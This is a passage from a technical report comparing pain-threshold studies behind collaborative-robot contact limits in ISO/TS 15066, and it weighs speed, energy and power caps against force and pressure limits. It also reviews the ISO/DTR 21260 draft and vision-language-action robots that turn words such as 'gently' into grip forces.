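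The standard's uniform factor of two for brief impacts doesn't fit the measurements well either. For force, the measured factors ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the dominant forefinger. The factor was below two at 17 of the 28 locations, so doubling a pain-based squeezing limit there would allow too much force. For pressure, the factors ranged from 1.2 to 4.7. Doubling is cautious for most of the hand but not for the breastbone, where the pain threshold for an impact was only slightly higher than for a squeeze.

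These factors are approximate. At most locations, one group of volunteers took the squeezing tests and another took the impact tests, so some of the difference in results may come from differences between the groups. The researchers also strapped the body parts in place for the impact tests, but the standard's limits for transient contact apply to body parts that can recoil.

In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a 13 kg pendulum at up to 2 m/s into the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32, leaving the limb free to recoil. For the thigh, their data give a limit of 311 N with a rounded metal cylinder and 255 N with a metal wedge. Both are higher than the Fraunhofer figure of 220 N but well below the standard's 440 N. For the upper arm, they found limits of 272 N with the cylinder and 168 N with the wedge, compared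 with 300 N in the standard. These men may have tolerated more force than the Fraunhofer volunteers because their limbs could recoil, but the impactors also differed, and the Fraunhofer groups included women.

The effect of contact area has also become less clear. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed three aluminium blocks, 7, 14 and 24 mm square, against six places on the arms and hands of 11 men. The men tolerated the most force from the middle block at all six places, although the largest should have been the easiest to bear, or at least no worse than the middle one. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 N with the small block, 64 N with the middle one and 32 N with the large one.

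The researchers then repeated the tests after numbing the skin with an anaesthetic cream. The men tolerated significantly more force from the small and large blocks, which is consistent with much of the pain coming from the skin. Above the elbow, the average force they tolerated from the large block rose from 32 to 77 N. But the cream made no significant difference with the middle block. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the load shifts from the skin to deeper tissue, but they do not establish the mechanism.

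The middle block's results may be atypical. Behrens and Pliske used the same type of block, and in their squeezing tests pain above the elbow began at 38 N on average, not 64 N. With 11 people in each group, chance could explain much of that gap. The Fraunhofer comparison of block and disc had more volunteers, but Lucas and colleagues kept the material the same, so their result adds to the doubt that area alone explained the difference between the two.

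### Why the Mainz and Fraunhofer pressures differ

The 11-person Fraunhofer control group felt pain at a much lower squeezing pressure than the Mainz volunteers on the abdomen as well as the dominant palm. Fraunhofer's limit for the abdomen was 40 N/cm², compared with 140 N/cm² in the standard.

*Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports a third set of results, from tests on 90 Korean men with a contact surface of the same size. The table shows the pressure at which three quarters of the measurements had reached the pain threshold.

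| Location | Mainz, used in the standard | Fraunhofer control group | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 N/cm² | 110 N/cm² | 124 N/cm² |
| Shin | 220 N/cm² | 210 N/cm² | 145 N/cm² |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 190 N/cm² | 180 N/cm² | 234 N/cm² |
| Non-dominant palm | 260 N/cm² | 70 N/cm² | 119 N/cm² |
| Thigh muscle | 250 N/cm² | 80 N/cm² | 94 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 140 N/cm² | 40 N/cm² | 91 N/cm² |

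The three laboratories' values roughly agree where bone lies close to the skin, as on the forehead and the back of the hand. On softer parts, the values from Mainz are far higher than those from the other two laboratories.

Because pain began at fairly similar forces in both laboratories, Behrens and Pliske suggest that the Mainz researchers may have analysed their pressure data differently.

The Fraunhofer results give another reason to doubt the Mainz squeezing limits. If those limits were right, people would tolerate less pressure in a brief impact than in a long squeeze at 18 of the 28 locations. On the abdomen, for example, the limit would be 50 N/cm² for an impact and 140 N/cm² for a squeeze. This is hard to believe, because the same tests showed that people tolerate more force in an impact. With Fraunhofer's own squeezing values, the pressure limit is higher for impacts at every location.

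The abdomen figure is also physically implausible. In the Fraunhofer control group, three quarters of the squeezes were painful by 34 N, with the block pushed several centimetres into the belly. A force of 34 N can produce 140 N/cm² over at most a quarter of a square centimetre, but the block's face measures almost two square centimetres. To reach that pressure, the load would have to be concentrated on a small part of the face, which is unlikely in such soft tissue, though a narrow peak along an edge is possible.

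The Fraunhofer values come from a small group, and the researchers had to estimate some of the pressures. The film didn't cover the block's whole face, so they filled in the gaps from the surrounding readings and could have missed a peak there.

Park and colleagues' results support Fraunhofer on the palm and thigh, and fall about halfway between the two on the abdomen. However, they asked their volunteers to stop at a pain score of 4 to 5 out of 10, described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door, which is more than slight pain. The pressures at which slight pain began were presumably lower, and so closer to Fraunhofer's on the softer parts of the body.

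DGUV reports that the standards committees have the Fraunhofer results and will consider them in the next revision. It says it is also updating its own guidance sheet. The Mainz pressure limits still apply until the standard is revised.

### Is the palm tougher than the back of the hand?

The answer depends on the quantity. For impacts on the dominant hand, Behrens and Pliske propose these limits:

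| Location | Peak pressure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 700 N/cm² | 320 N |
| Palm | 330 N/cm² | 480 N |

The back of the hand tolerates about twice as much pressure as the palm, but only two-thirds as much force.

The two columns come from different probes, but the reversal also appears when the same block strikes the same 20 people. Pain began at an average force of 184 N and an average peak pressure of 271 N/cm² on the palm, compared with 109 N and 545 N/cm² on the back of the hand. The back of the hand reached a higher pressure with less force, presumably because its bones concentrate the load, as they do in a squeeze.

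A body part can therefore have a high pressure limit because it spreads a load badly, even if it can't take a harder push. The force results are a better guide to where a robot should touch someone with a given tool, and they support choosing the palm, although an engineer who compared only the pressure limits would choose the back of the hand.

Ranking body parts by how far the probe sinks in before pain begins gives yet another order. In the squeezing tests with the block, pain began at an average depth of 2 mm on the forehead and 48 mm on the abdomen, but the abdomen hurt at a lower force (28 N, compared with 47 N on the forehead).

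Behrens and Elkmann give two examples from a separate study of how injuries begin, in which a pendulum of about 16.5 kg struck volunteers. An impact at 1 m/s had a peak force of 928 N and a peak pressure of 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. Another at 1.1 m/s had a peak force of only 292 N but a peak pressure of 366 N/cm², and the pain rating was slightly higher, at 4. Two ratings can't establish a rule, but they show that force alone can be a poor predictor of pain when the contact surface changes.

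### At the limit, most people already feel pain

To set one limit from many people's pain thresholds, researchers have to choose a point in the distribution. The standard's pressure limits and the force and pressure limits that Behrens and Pliske propose all use the third quartile, which is the value that three quarters of the thresholds do not exceed.

At such a limit, about three quarters of the people tested had already felt slight pain. Keeping three quarters of them free of pain would require a limit at the first quartile of their pain thresholds.

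The choice of percentile makes a large difference. In Park and colleagues' data for the abdomen, the first quartile is 54 N/cm² and the third is 91 N/cm². Sparing 95 per cent of the men the level of pain in that study would require a limit of 34 N/cm². For the back of the hand, the limit would have to fall from 234 to 99 N/cm².

The standard's force limits come from the injury review rather than this rule, but for some body parts the result is similar. When the foam disc squeezed the back of the non-dominant hand, the third quartile was 143 N, almost the same as the standard's 140 N. A broad surface pressing on a trapped hand at the limit would therefore hurt nearly three quarters of people at least slightly.

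The rule makes more sense for accidents at work, because the pain is slight, the contact is supposed to be rare, and the main purpose is to prevent injury. In their impact study, Han and colleagues defend the third quartile partly because the only mild injuries they saw were two cases of reddened skin, with no bruises. The insurer of the Fraunhofer volunteers never had to pay for an injury.

This defence depends on pain starting well before injury. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work by Behrens and Elkmann, in which injury required about three times as much force as slight pain. In their 2019 slides, however, Behrens and Elkmann state that pain thresholds are higher than injury thresholds, which would make pain a poor warning. That may be a slip, since the slides describe a pilot study with only 21 places for volunteers and the later account puts the pain threshold below the injury threshold.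 Behrens and Elkmann also note in the slides that looking at the skin can miss injuries that an MRI scan detects.

Han, Park and colleagues worry in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) that limits based on the onset of pain are too strict and make robots too slow to be productive. They measured when pain began in 40 young men and how much they could bear. They describe the onset of pain as the level after which a person would be willing to use the robot again without changes to it.

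That describes a tolerable collision well, but a person who asks for a gentle touch expects no pain. The standard lets a robot press on a forearm with 160 N. In the stroking experiment by Ali and colleagues, volunteers most liked a force of 0.4 N on the forearm, 1/400 of that limit. Stroking and pressing are different actions, but a robot that used the safety limit as its target for gentleness would apply far too much force.

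### Differences between people, and the people nobody tested

A single limit also doesn't show how much people differ. When the foam disc squeezed the back of the non-dominant hand, pain began at forces from 21 to 263 N. On the palm of the same hand, the range was 6 to 525 N. These are the extremes of about 200 trials at each location, so an inattentive volunteer or a late press of the switch could have produced some of them.

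Most of the variation seems to be between people, though. When Lucas and colleagues repeated a test three times on the same man under the same conditions, the results typically varied by about 14 per cent. Park and colleagues found good repeatability at most sites but poor repeatability on the back of the hand. A robot that always works with the same person could perhaps learn that person's limits, but a limit for a whole factory has to cover people whose thresholds differ severalfold.

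Sex and age also affect pain thresholds, but the samples are narrow. The Fraunhofer groups had 68 men and 44 women, while Park and colleagues, Lucas and colleagues and both studies led by Han tested only men. Behrens and Elkmann report that sex had a significant effect on pain thresholds. According to research that Lucas and colleagues cite, younger women tend to have lower thresholds than men of the same age, so limits based on young men may be too high for young women.

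Studies disagree on how age affects thresholds. In Park and colleagues' study, men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men at every site, by up to a third, but Lucas and colleagues cite several studies that found lower thresholds in older people. Park's oldest volunteers were 50, so the study can't show how thresholds change in old age.

The Fraunhofer researchers excluded anyone over working age and anyone whose health might have put them at risk or distorted the results. None of these experiments included children or frail people, and no one pressed on volunteers' eyes or throats to find a limit. DGUV's guidance is that a robot must never touch the eyes or throat.

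## Speed and energy as limits: what they capture and what they miss

Force and pressure exist only once a robot touches something. Before contact, a robot can control its speed and, through its speed, its kinetic energy.

### The fixed speed cap

Speed is the easiest of the four quantities to limit. A robot can calculate its speed from its joint sensors, and it needs no information about the person to obey a speed limit. According to ISO, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 lists monitoring speed limits among a robot's safety functions.

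The standards had a rule for reduced speed before they had limits for each part of the body. ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), the first edition of ISO 10218-1, has a clause on reduced speed control and a separate one on collaborative operation. The present cap on reduced speed, 0.25 m/s, is the same for every robot and every part of the body. A slow arm gives people time to step back or press a stop button, so a cap makes sense where they are supposed to avoid contact, but it is a poor guide to what happens if contact occurs.

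According to DGUV, the body-part limits in ISO/TS 15066 go back to the BGIA recommendations. Under ISO/TS 15066, the allowed speed depends on which body part the robot might hit, and these speeds vary too much for one cap to suit every body part. By Zanella and colleagues' averages for a Franka arm, a cap of 0.25 m/s is slightly too fast around a face but less than a third of the 0.83 m/s allowed for a lower leg. It is needlessly slow around a free hand, where even the 4 kg robot from the earlier example could move more than five times as fast. With the standard's rule-of-thumb mass for the robot arm, the limit for a face that can recoil falls to 0.15 m/s.

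### When speed is the better limit, and when energy is

A cap on speed doesn't account for the robot's mass, but a cap on kinetic energy, ½·m·v², does. The table uses the collision model to compare the two caps for impacts on a hand with the specification's stiffness of 75 N/mm. The first three robots have the same speed, and the last three have the same kinetic energy.

| Robot's effective mass | Impact speed | Kinetic energy | Peak force, free hand | Peak force, trapped hand |
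|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.25 m/s | 0.031 J | 42 N | 68 N |
| 100 kg | 0.25 m/s | 3.1 J | 53 N | 685 N |
| 4 kg | 0.25 m/s | 0.125 J | 49 N | 137 N |
| 1 kg | 0.5 m/s | 0.125 J | 84 N | 137 N |
| 100 kg | 0.05 m/s | 0.125 J | 11 N | 137 N |

A speed cap limits force well when the hand is free, because the hand is so light that it moves off with the robot. Even an infinitely heavy machine at 0.25 m/s would produce only 53 N. If the hand is trapped, the same cap allows 68 N to 685 N, depending on the robot's mass. Energy, by contrast, determines the force on a trapped hand exactly, but at a given energy the force on a free hand varies nearly eightfold.

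Zanella and colleagues, who derive both extremes, warn that the heavy robot keeps most of its kinetic energy after the force has peaked. This energy can cause harm later, for instance by throwing the body part against something.

The 2025 standard still caps speed for its lower class of small robots, but it also limits their total mass and force. According to The Robot Report, robots in this class may do certain collaborative tasks without any safety features, whereas larger ones need additional safeguards. The mass and force limits make up for much of what a speed cap alone leaves out. Even if the whole 10 kg allowed in the 2023 draft struck a trapped hand at 0.25 m/s, the model gives a first peak of 217 N, below the 280 N limit for a brief impact. None of the three limits covers contact area, so a small robot holding a screwdriver could still injure someone.

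### The case for an energy budget

Energy combines mass and speed in a single number, which a controller can treat as a budget. Benzi and colleagues argue that the limit in ISO/TS 15066 is originally a limit on energy, which the specification converts to a speed limit by making assumptions about the robot's mass and the collision. Their controller limits energy directly.

The control software limits the robot's kinetic energy by tracking how much more the robot is allowed to gain. This running total is called an energy tank. In every control cycle, the software calculates how much energy the motors are about to add, by multiplying their force by the robot's velocity and the length of the cycle, and subtracts that amount from the tank. If the tank holds too little, the software scales the force down, to zero if necessary. A robot that starts from rest can therefore never have more kinetic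 energy than the tank held at the beginning. The software doesn't need to know the robot's effective mass, and the energy limit can change with the body part nearest to the robot. Benzi and colleagues have tested the method only in simulation.

The energy tank limits impacts but not squeezing. Benzi and colleagues add any energy the robot loses to its surroundings back to the tank, so that a collision doesn't drain it. The same rule would return the energy a robot uses to slowly compress a trapped hand, so its motors could keep pushing.

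Choosing the tank's initial energy is also difficult in this kind of controller. According to Zanella and colleagues, too little can stop the robot before it finishes its task, while far too much means the tank never intervenes.

Injury research also supports using energy limits. Many early safety limits for robots were energy limits, because car-safety researchers had already measured how much energy it takes to break bones and tear tissue. In skull experiments cited by Zanella and colleagues, the energy needed for a fracture changed relatively little with loading speed, while the peak force changed more. Injury thresholds also vary less from person to person than pain thresholds, because pain is subjective.

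Energy is force multiplied by distance, not time, which casts doubt on Zanella and colleagues' further claim that it has the advantage of combining force with duration and so capturing the accumulated load of a long squeeze. A robot that presses on a hand with 140 N stores about 0.13 J in the tissue as the tissue compresses. If the robot then holds still for an hour, it transfers almost no more energy, although the person would certainly notice the difference between a brief press and an hour-long one.

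### The same energy through a needle and a foam ball

Energy predicts injury better than it predicts pain. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle exerts a pressure of more than 1,000 N/cm² and causes sharp pain, while the ball exerts less than 50 N/cm² and causes dull pain or none. They explain that pain doesn't rise in proportion to energy because it depends on how quickly and unevenly the tissue deforms and on how densely the nerve endings are packed.

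The injury data also can't show when a living person starts to feel sore or bruised, because they come mainly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. A limit based on broken bones would be far too high for gentle contact, such as a robot placing its hand on someone's shoulder.

Dividing the energy by the contact area distinguishes the needle from the foam ball. The ball in the earlier example carries 0.5 J and flattens over about 30 cm², so it delivers about 0.017 J/cm². The same 0.5 J through a needle tip of 0.1 mm² would be 500 J/cm², about 30,000 times as much.

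Even energy per area doesn't determine the force, which also depends on stiffness. One joule per square centimetre can come from a high pressure that pushes the tissue in slightly or a low pressure that pushes it in a long way. In the spring model, the sustained force limits correspond to 0.13 J for a hand and 0.63 J for a back. A single energy limit for the whole body would have to be low enough for the hand, which would make it almost five times stricter than necessary for the back.

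### How quickly the energy arrives

Some researchers want to limit power as well as energy. Power is the rate at which energy is transferred, measured in watts (joules per second). Zanella and colleagues report recent findings that a robot can stay within its energy limit and still make sudden, dangerous movements if it releases the energy too quickly. Research on head injuries supports limiting power. One measure, Head Impact Power, uses the probability of concussion to estimate the minimum power needed to cause an injury.

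Power also distinguishes sudden from gradual contact, which force, pressure and energy can fail to do. When the 4 kg robot strikes a trapped hand at 0.25 m/s, the force reaches 137 N in about 11 milliseconds and the tissue absorbs 0.125 J, an average power of 11 watts. If the robot instead builds up to 137 N over two seconds, it puts the same energy into the same tissue at an average power of 0.06 watts.

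But a limit on power couldn't replace the other limits. The power going into the tissue is the force multiplied by the speed of compression, so a vice that pushes with 1,000 N while closing at a millimetre per second delivers only 1 watt, and none once its jaws stop moving.

Engineers also have to distinguish motor power from impact power. Zanella and colleagues describe controllers that limit motor power by adding damping or restricting the flow out of an energy tank. But a robot can build up 0.125 J over one second, at an average of 0.125 W, and then release all of it into a hand in a hundredth of a second. A limit on motor power prevents a sudden shove during contact, but the robot's speed or energy still has to be low when it makes contact.

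Limiting energy and power together is also hard. Zanella and colleagues discuss one controller that can strictly limit either quantity but not both at once. Other controllers use a fixed power limit, which can be stricter than necessary when the surroundings are unpredictable.

### A draft with limits on energy, force and pressure

ISO/DTR 21260, a draft ISO report on machinery in general, combines several quantities and accounts for how often a machine touches the same person.

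| Type of contact | How often | Energy per area | Force | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief impact | Any number of times | 0.18 J/cm² | 44 N | 56 N/cm² |
| Brief impact | At most once a day | 1.0 J/cm² | 120 N | 150 N/cm² |
| Sustained contact | Any number of times | no limit given | 22 N | 28 N/cm² |
| Sustained contact | At most once a day | no limit given | 43 N | 54 N/cm² |

The draft sets the limits for unrestricted contact below the level that causes pain. The once-a-day limits for impacts are above that level and allow a higher risk of slight injuries such as minor bruises. Distinguishing contacts by how often they happen is sensible, though the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 don't do it. A bump that a factory worker would tolerate once a year would be intolerable every few minutes, and a care robot might touch the same person dozens of times a day.

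An earlier version from 2018, which ISO intended as a full standard, divided brief impacts more finely. It separated contacts that happened more than once an hour, occasional contacts, and those that happened less than once a week. A rare contact that the person didn't expect counted as occasional. The draft also used power to sort contacts, and treated a contact as static if energy arrived at less than 2 joules per second or if the force lasted more than half a second. The slow vice would therefore have counted as static and been subject to limits on force and pressure. The draft covered care and domestic robots, and its examples included a motorised desk and a collapsing ladder. CEN, the European standards body, abandoned its parallel version.

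The 2025 draft is narrower. It covers only adults and only contacts up to the shoulders, and it excludes sharp surfaces and injuries from a fall after the contact. The contact area must be at least 0.8 cm², and the radius must be at least 0.3 mm for edges and 4 mm for corners.

The draft's limits are much lower than those for collaborative robots. ISO/TS 15066 allows a sustained push of 210 N on the shoulder, more than nine times the draft's 22 N. One reason is that the draft has a single set of limits for the whole body below the neck, so they have to suit the most sensitive parts. In the Fraunhofer squeezing tests, pain on the abdomen began at 28 N on average, which is above the draft's limit, but some individual thresholds were far lower, so the limit can't guarantee that nobody will feel pain.

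Sliding contact is a separate group with a limit on shear stress, the sideways force on the skin divided by the contact area. The limit is 5 N/cm² for a single slide. For repeated rubbing, it depends on the duration and is 2.5 N/cm² beyond 30 minutes. Pleasant stroking is far below both values. Even if friction were as strong as the downward push, the heaviest stroke in the experiment by Ali and colleagues would have produced less than 0.1 N/cm².

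The sliding group also covers lifting or moving a person, which takes more than 22 N. The draft allows whatever force the lift needs and says the machine can apply it progressively. In these cases, how the force builds up matters more than keeping it low.

The draft came close to publication. Voting ended on 18 September 2025, and a day later Certifico's *ISO/TR 21260* (2025), a notice from an Italian safety publisher, listed the report as in its final production steps. But ISO's project record shows that the draft was sent back to the committee on 6 October 2025 and that this stage was completed in February 2026. In June 2026, ISO still listed the draft as under development at the same stage. Its numbers are therefore proposals, and even if published, the technical report would offer guidance rather than requirements.

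### Do the draft's limits agree with one another?

Each force limit in the draft is the pressure limit multiplied by the minimum contact area of 0.8 cm², rounded down. For example, 56 N/cm² × 0.8 cm² is 44.8 N, and the draft gives 44 N. The force limit therefore doesn't reflect a separate kind of harm, unlike the one in ISO/TS 15066.

It also makes no allowance for padding. A hand with a contact area of 100 cm² may press continuously with only 22 N, which is 0.22 N/cm² if the pressure is even. For any permitted area, an evenly spread force that meets the force limit also meets the pressure limit, so the pressure limit matters only when a ridge or knuckle concentrates the load.

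The energy limit is harder to reconcile with the other two. The draft describes 44 N as the maximum force "generated by the above energy", but the force that a given amount of energy generates depends on the stiffness of the tissue. Over 0.8 cm², the limit of 0.18 J/cm² allows 0.144 J. If the tissue acts as a spring of stiffness k and absorbs all of that energy, the peak force is √(2·k·0.144). This equals 44 N only if k is about 6.7 N/mm, which means the tissue compresses by 6.5 mm.

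The specification's stiffness for a hand is 11 times higher, so the energy limit alone would allow a peak force of 147 N there, more than three times the force limit. On the back, with a stiffness of 35 N/mm, it would allow 100 N. The once-a-day limits have the same problem. The energy and force limits agree at a stiffness of 9 N/mm, but on a hand the energy limit would allow 346 N instead of 120 N. The draft takes its once-a-day energy and pressure limits from different studies, which may be why they don't match.

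A larger contact area makes the mismatch worse, because the allowed energy grows with the area while the force limit stays the same. At 10 cm², the energy limit is 1.8 J, and the two limits agree only at a stiffness of about 0.5 N/mm. The air-filled robot pads described earlier were stiffer, at about 3 N/mm.

An energy limit also depends on which energy an engineer counts. The 2018 draft started with the machine's kinetic energy and subtracted what the machine absorbs and what goes into moving the body. The 2025 draft limits "supplied energy", which it defines as the kinetic energy supplied to the person at contact. For the 4 kg robot at 0.25 m/s, supplied energy could mean the robot's entire 0.125 J or only the 0.016 J that compresses a free hand.

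Either way, the robot meets the energy limit that applies however often contact occurs. But it exceeds the 44 N force limit, exerting 49 N on a free hand and 137 N on a trapped one. The force on the trapped hand is also above the limit for contact once a day. An engineer who used only the energy limit, and counted all of the robot's kinetic energy, would let it approach a trapped hand at 0.27 m/s. To meet the force limit, it would have to slow to 0.08 m/s.

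## What language-driven robots have been built to treat as gentle

Researchers who build language-driven robots have to decide what "gently" means, which engineers who apply the standards never have to do. Since 2025 several groups have published systems that turn the word into a number, nearly always some kind of force. The systems differ in which force the word changes, who set its size and how the groups checked the result.

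### Learning the word from demonstrations

Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers usually start with a model already trained on text, images and robot recordings, then train it further on their own examples. An ordinary model outputs only positions, so it has no force setting to change when someone tells it to insert a plug gently.

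The model in *Tactile-VLA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also receives readings from touch sensors on the gripper, and it outputs a target force with each target position. A controller compares the target force with the measured force. If the difference is large enough, it shifts the commanded position, so the robot pushes a little further when the force is too low and backs off when it is too high. The controller adjusts the push on the object through the gripper's position, and the grip force through the distance between the fingers.

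The model learned its force words from demonstrations with a USB plug, which people recorded using a handheld gripper that let them feel the contact. They recorded 100 demonstrations of soft handling and 100 of hard handling, so they decided how much force "softly" stood for. After training, the robot inserted the plug with 0.51 N for "softly" and 2.57 N for "hard". It also responded sensibly to two words that were not in the training data, using 0.75 N for "gently" and 1.98 N for "firmly". Two standard models without the touch sensors or force output pushed with 2.2 to 2.8 N whatever the word.

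Huang and colleagues then tried the words on a charger, which the robot had learned to plug in from demonstrations without force words. It used 4.68 N for "softly" and 9.13 N for "hard". "Softly" still produced less force than "hard", but a soft charger insertion took almost twice the force of a hard USB insertion, and the ratio between the two words fell from five to two. Some change is desirable, since a stiff socket needs a bigger push than a loose one, but it means that "softly" had no fixed value in newtons even within one robot.

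All of these are insertion forces. For grip force, Huang and colleagues used no force words and tested whether the robot could judge from an object's appearance how hard to hold it. A grasp succeeded if the robot lifted the object at the first attempt without visibly deforming it. The robot succeeded in ten out of ten trials with a blueberry and nine out of ten with a paper box, although it had trained on neither. This test judges a grip by its effect on the object rather than by how the robot applies it. The result also depends partly on pressure, since a narrow fingertip dents a berry more easily than a wide one. A bruise that appeared the next day would not count as a failure.

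### One label for two gripper settings

In *Tabero*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure gentleness directly. Working entirely in simulation, they replayed existing recordings of robot tasks with a gripper that had touch sensors. They added "gently" or "softly" to the instruction when they set the gripper's stiffness and damping low, and "firmly" or "tightly" when they set both high.

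The gripper's force follows the equation

F = K_p·(p_target − p) + K_d·(ṗ_target − ṗ)

Here p is the opening between the fingers, ṗ is how fast it changes, K_p is the stiffness and K_d is the damping. If the target opening is narrower than the object, the fingers stop at its surface while the controller keeps pushing them inward. The steady grip force then equals the stiffness multiplied by the difference between the actual and target openings. If that difference is 1 centimetre, a stiffness of 2,000 N/m gives 20 N and a stiffness of 200 N/m gives 2 N.

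The damping term matters at first touch, while the fingers are still moving. Wu and colleagues describe the impact force as proportional to the damping times the closing speed. At a closing speed of 0.1 m/s, damping of 100 N·s/m contributes 10 N, and 10 N·s/m contributes 1 N.

The researchers reduced stiffness and damping together, to 25 or 10 per cent of the firm setting, so no episode combined low damping with high stiffness. A model trained on these episodes can't learn whether "gently" refers to the first touch or the hold, and the labels can't describe a soft touch followed by a secure hold, which a person could want. The arm also followed the same recorded motion at every setting, so nothing in the training data linked "gently" to a slower approach.

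The researchers chose these values themselves, without asking anyone to demonstrate or rate a gentle grip. Their "firm" setting is the simulator's default for this gripper, so a robot told to hold something firmly uses the same grip it would use without that instruction.

### What "gently" changed, and what it didn't

The main test used nine tasks in which the robot picked up a grocery item, such as alphabet soup, and put it in a basket. The table gives the results for the model trained with the 10 per cent setting as "gentle". The peaks are averages of the highest 5 per cent of readings, and the push is the net force of both fingers on the object.

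| Word in the instruction | Average grip force | Peak grip force | Peak push on the object | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "firmly" or "tightly" | 32.4 N | 62.7 N | 6.9 N | 0.86 |
| "gently" or "softly" | 3.7 N | 11.4 N | 5.1 N | 0.52 |
| "lightly" (not in training) | 14.5 N | 40.8 N | 7.6 N | 0.61 |
| "forcefully" (not in training) | 18.1 N | 49.7 N | 6.3 N | 0.64 |

Wu and colleagues define grip force as twice the smaller of the two finger forces, so at a grip force of 3.7 N each finger presses with a little under 2 N.

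When told to act "gently", the robot cut its average grip to about a ninth of its firm value and its peak grip to less than a fifth, but it lowered its peak push on the object by only a quarter. Wu and colleagues include peak push to capture events such as impacts, so the robot seems to have bumped things almost as hard when told to be gentle. That fits the training data, in which only the gripper settings changed.

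The lighter grip also made the robot much less reliable. Friction has to support the object's weight, and with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a grip of 3.7 N can hold only about 190 grams. With the 25 per cent setting as "gentle", the average grip was 8.5 N and the success rate was 0.79. A person who asks for a gentle grip presumably doesn't want the object dropped, so the lowest grip force is not always the best reading of "gentle".

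The results for unfamiliar words are weaker than their correct order suggests. "Lightly" is close in meaning to "gently" but produced about four times the grip force. "Forcefully" produced little more than half the force of "firmly", and only 3.6 N more than "lightly". Wu and colleagues take the results as a sign of some understanding, with room for improvement. Two other versions of the model also got the order right, but with even smaller gaps between "lightly" and "forcefully", of 1.5 N and 1.2 N.

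Alternatively, the model may have hardly recognised the new words and defaulted to an intermediate force. The midpoint of the two trained forces is 18 N, almost exactly the result for "forcefully". An average of 18 N could also come from a mixture of firm and gentle grips. In either case, the robot would grip with a very different force if someone said "lightly" instead of "gently".

The same setting also produced different forces on different objects. When the researchers replayed ten grocery tasks, the average grip ranged from 22.6 to 89.9 N at the firm setting, from 4.3 to 24.0 N at the 25 per cent setting and from 3.4 to 9.9 N at the 10 per cent setting. The "gentle" grip on one object was therefore stronger than the "firm" grip on another. Object width probably explains much of this variation, since a wide object leaves the fingers farther from their target. People also adjust "gentle"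 to the object, but they adjust for its weight or fragility, and width is a poor guide to either.

### A word with no force to control

In another version of the experiment, the model could only tell the gripper to open or close, and the grip averaged 34.6 N for "gently" and 35.8 N for "firmly". The word made almost no difference because the gripper ran at full stiffness during the test. The recordings for this version came from a gripper at the 10 per cent setting, but they contained only open and close commands.

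The robot that did not loosen its grip succeeded in 87 per cent of the gentle trials, compared with 52 per cent for the robot that did. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have ranked the first robot higher, even though it did not respond to the word "gentle".

Wu and colleagues at first attributed the problem to the missing touch sensors, but *Tacinf* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, places more emphasis on whether the model learns to predict a force. A model that received no touch readings but was trained with fingertip forces as targets gripped with 30.4 N for "firmly" and 3.1 N for "gently", and succeeded in 45 per cent of the gentle trials. Three models that received touch readings but had no force targets succeeded in 1 per cent. The low-level controller used measured forces in every case, so the robot still needs force sensing,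 but the larger model can apparently choose a suitable force from the instruction and the images.

### From simulation to a real gripper

Wu and colleagues use the same labels in Tacinf and credit the idea to Tactile-VLA. They leave the adverb out when a task inherently needs a lot of force, such as wiping a blackboard. This avoids contradictory examples, but it also leaves the robot with no examples of wiping a board gently. In the Tactile-VLA experiments, wiping chalk with 3.5 N failed, and the robot succeeded only after raising the force to 6.7 N. A person who asks for gentle wiping probably wants the lowest force that still cleans the board, but none of the labels mean that.

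The Tacinf team also tested the words on a real arm with touch-sensing fingertips. The robot picked up a Vitasoy drink, a Coca-Cola and a cookie, using models trained for these tasks only in simulation. For four models, the team measured force both in simulation and on the real arm.

| Model | Firm, simulated | Gentle, simulated | Firm, real | Gentle, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch as forces, added late in the network | 19.2 N | 7.0 N | 11.5 N | 8.6 N |
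| Touch as forces, added early in the network | 19.8 N | 7.7 N | 9.5 N | 5.7 N |
| Touch as movements of dots on the fingertip | 20.2 N | 7.7 N | 15.6 N | 9.4 N |
| Touch as images of the fingertip | 19.9 N | 8.1 N | 14.1 N | 9.4 N |

These are averages over the three objects. "Gently" reduced the grip by about 60 per cent in simulation but only 25 to 40 per cent on the real robot. The firm grip was stronger than the gentle one in all twelve pairings of model and object, though in one case by only 0.6 N.

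The choice of model could affect grip force more than the choice of word. When told to be gentle, the four models gripped the cookie with 3.1 to 10.6 N, and two of them gripped it harder than another model did when told to be firm. Replacing only the robot's software could therefore change how hard it grips when told to be gentle.

The measurements are approximate. A single fingertip's reading depends on where the object touches it, so the researchers add the readings from both fingertips and use the sum only to compare trends. They also state that their test of force words "does not calibrate absolute force magnitudes".

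Tacinf relies more on human judgement than Tabero does. It compares the force each model predicted with the average grip force of a human operator who had carried out the same instruction by remote control. The average difference was at most 1.4 N in simulation and ranged from 0.9 to 4.1 N on the real robot. An operator's grip is better evidence of what people mean by an instruction than a simulator's default setting, but for a robot that touches people, the person being touched would be a better judge than the operator.

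### Separate dials for speed and force

*Bi-LAT* (2025), from a group at the University of Osaka, describes a robot that learned from demonstrations of "softly grasp the cup" and "strongly grasp the cup". Its joint angles and torques differed between the two instructions. When the researchers trained a model on the same demonstrations without the words, it merged the two kinds of grasp and tended towards the strong one. A robot that learns from mixed examples may therefore default to a firm grip unless someone tells it to grip softly.

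Kobayashi, Kobayashi and Uranishi (2026), in *Bi-MoDe*, replaced the words with two controls, one for speed and one for contact force, because a phrase doesn't correspond to a reproducible amount of force. They describe the choices as "slowly or quickly, gently or firmly", so they use "gently" to refer only to force, and a gentle movement can be fast.

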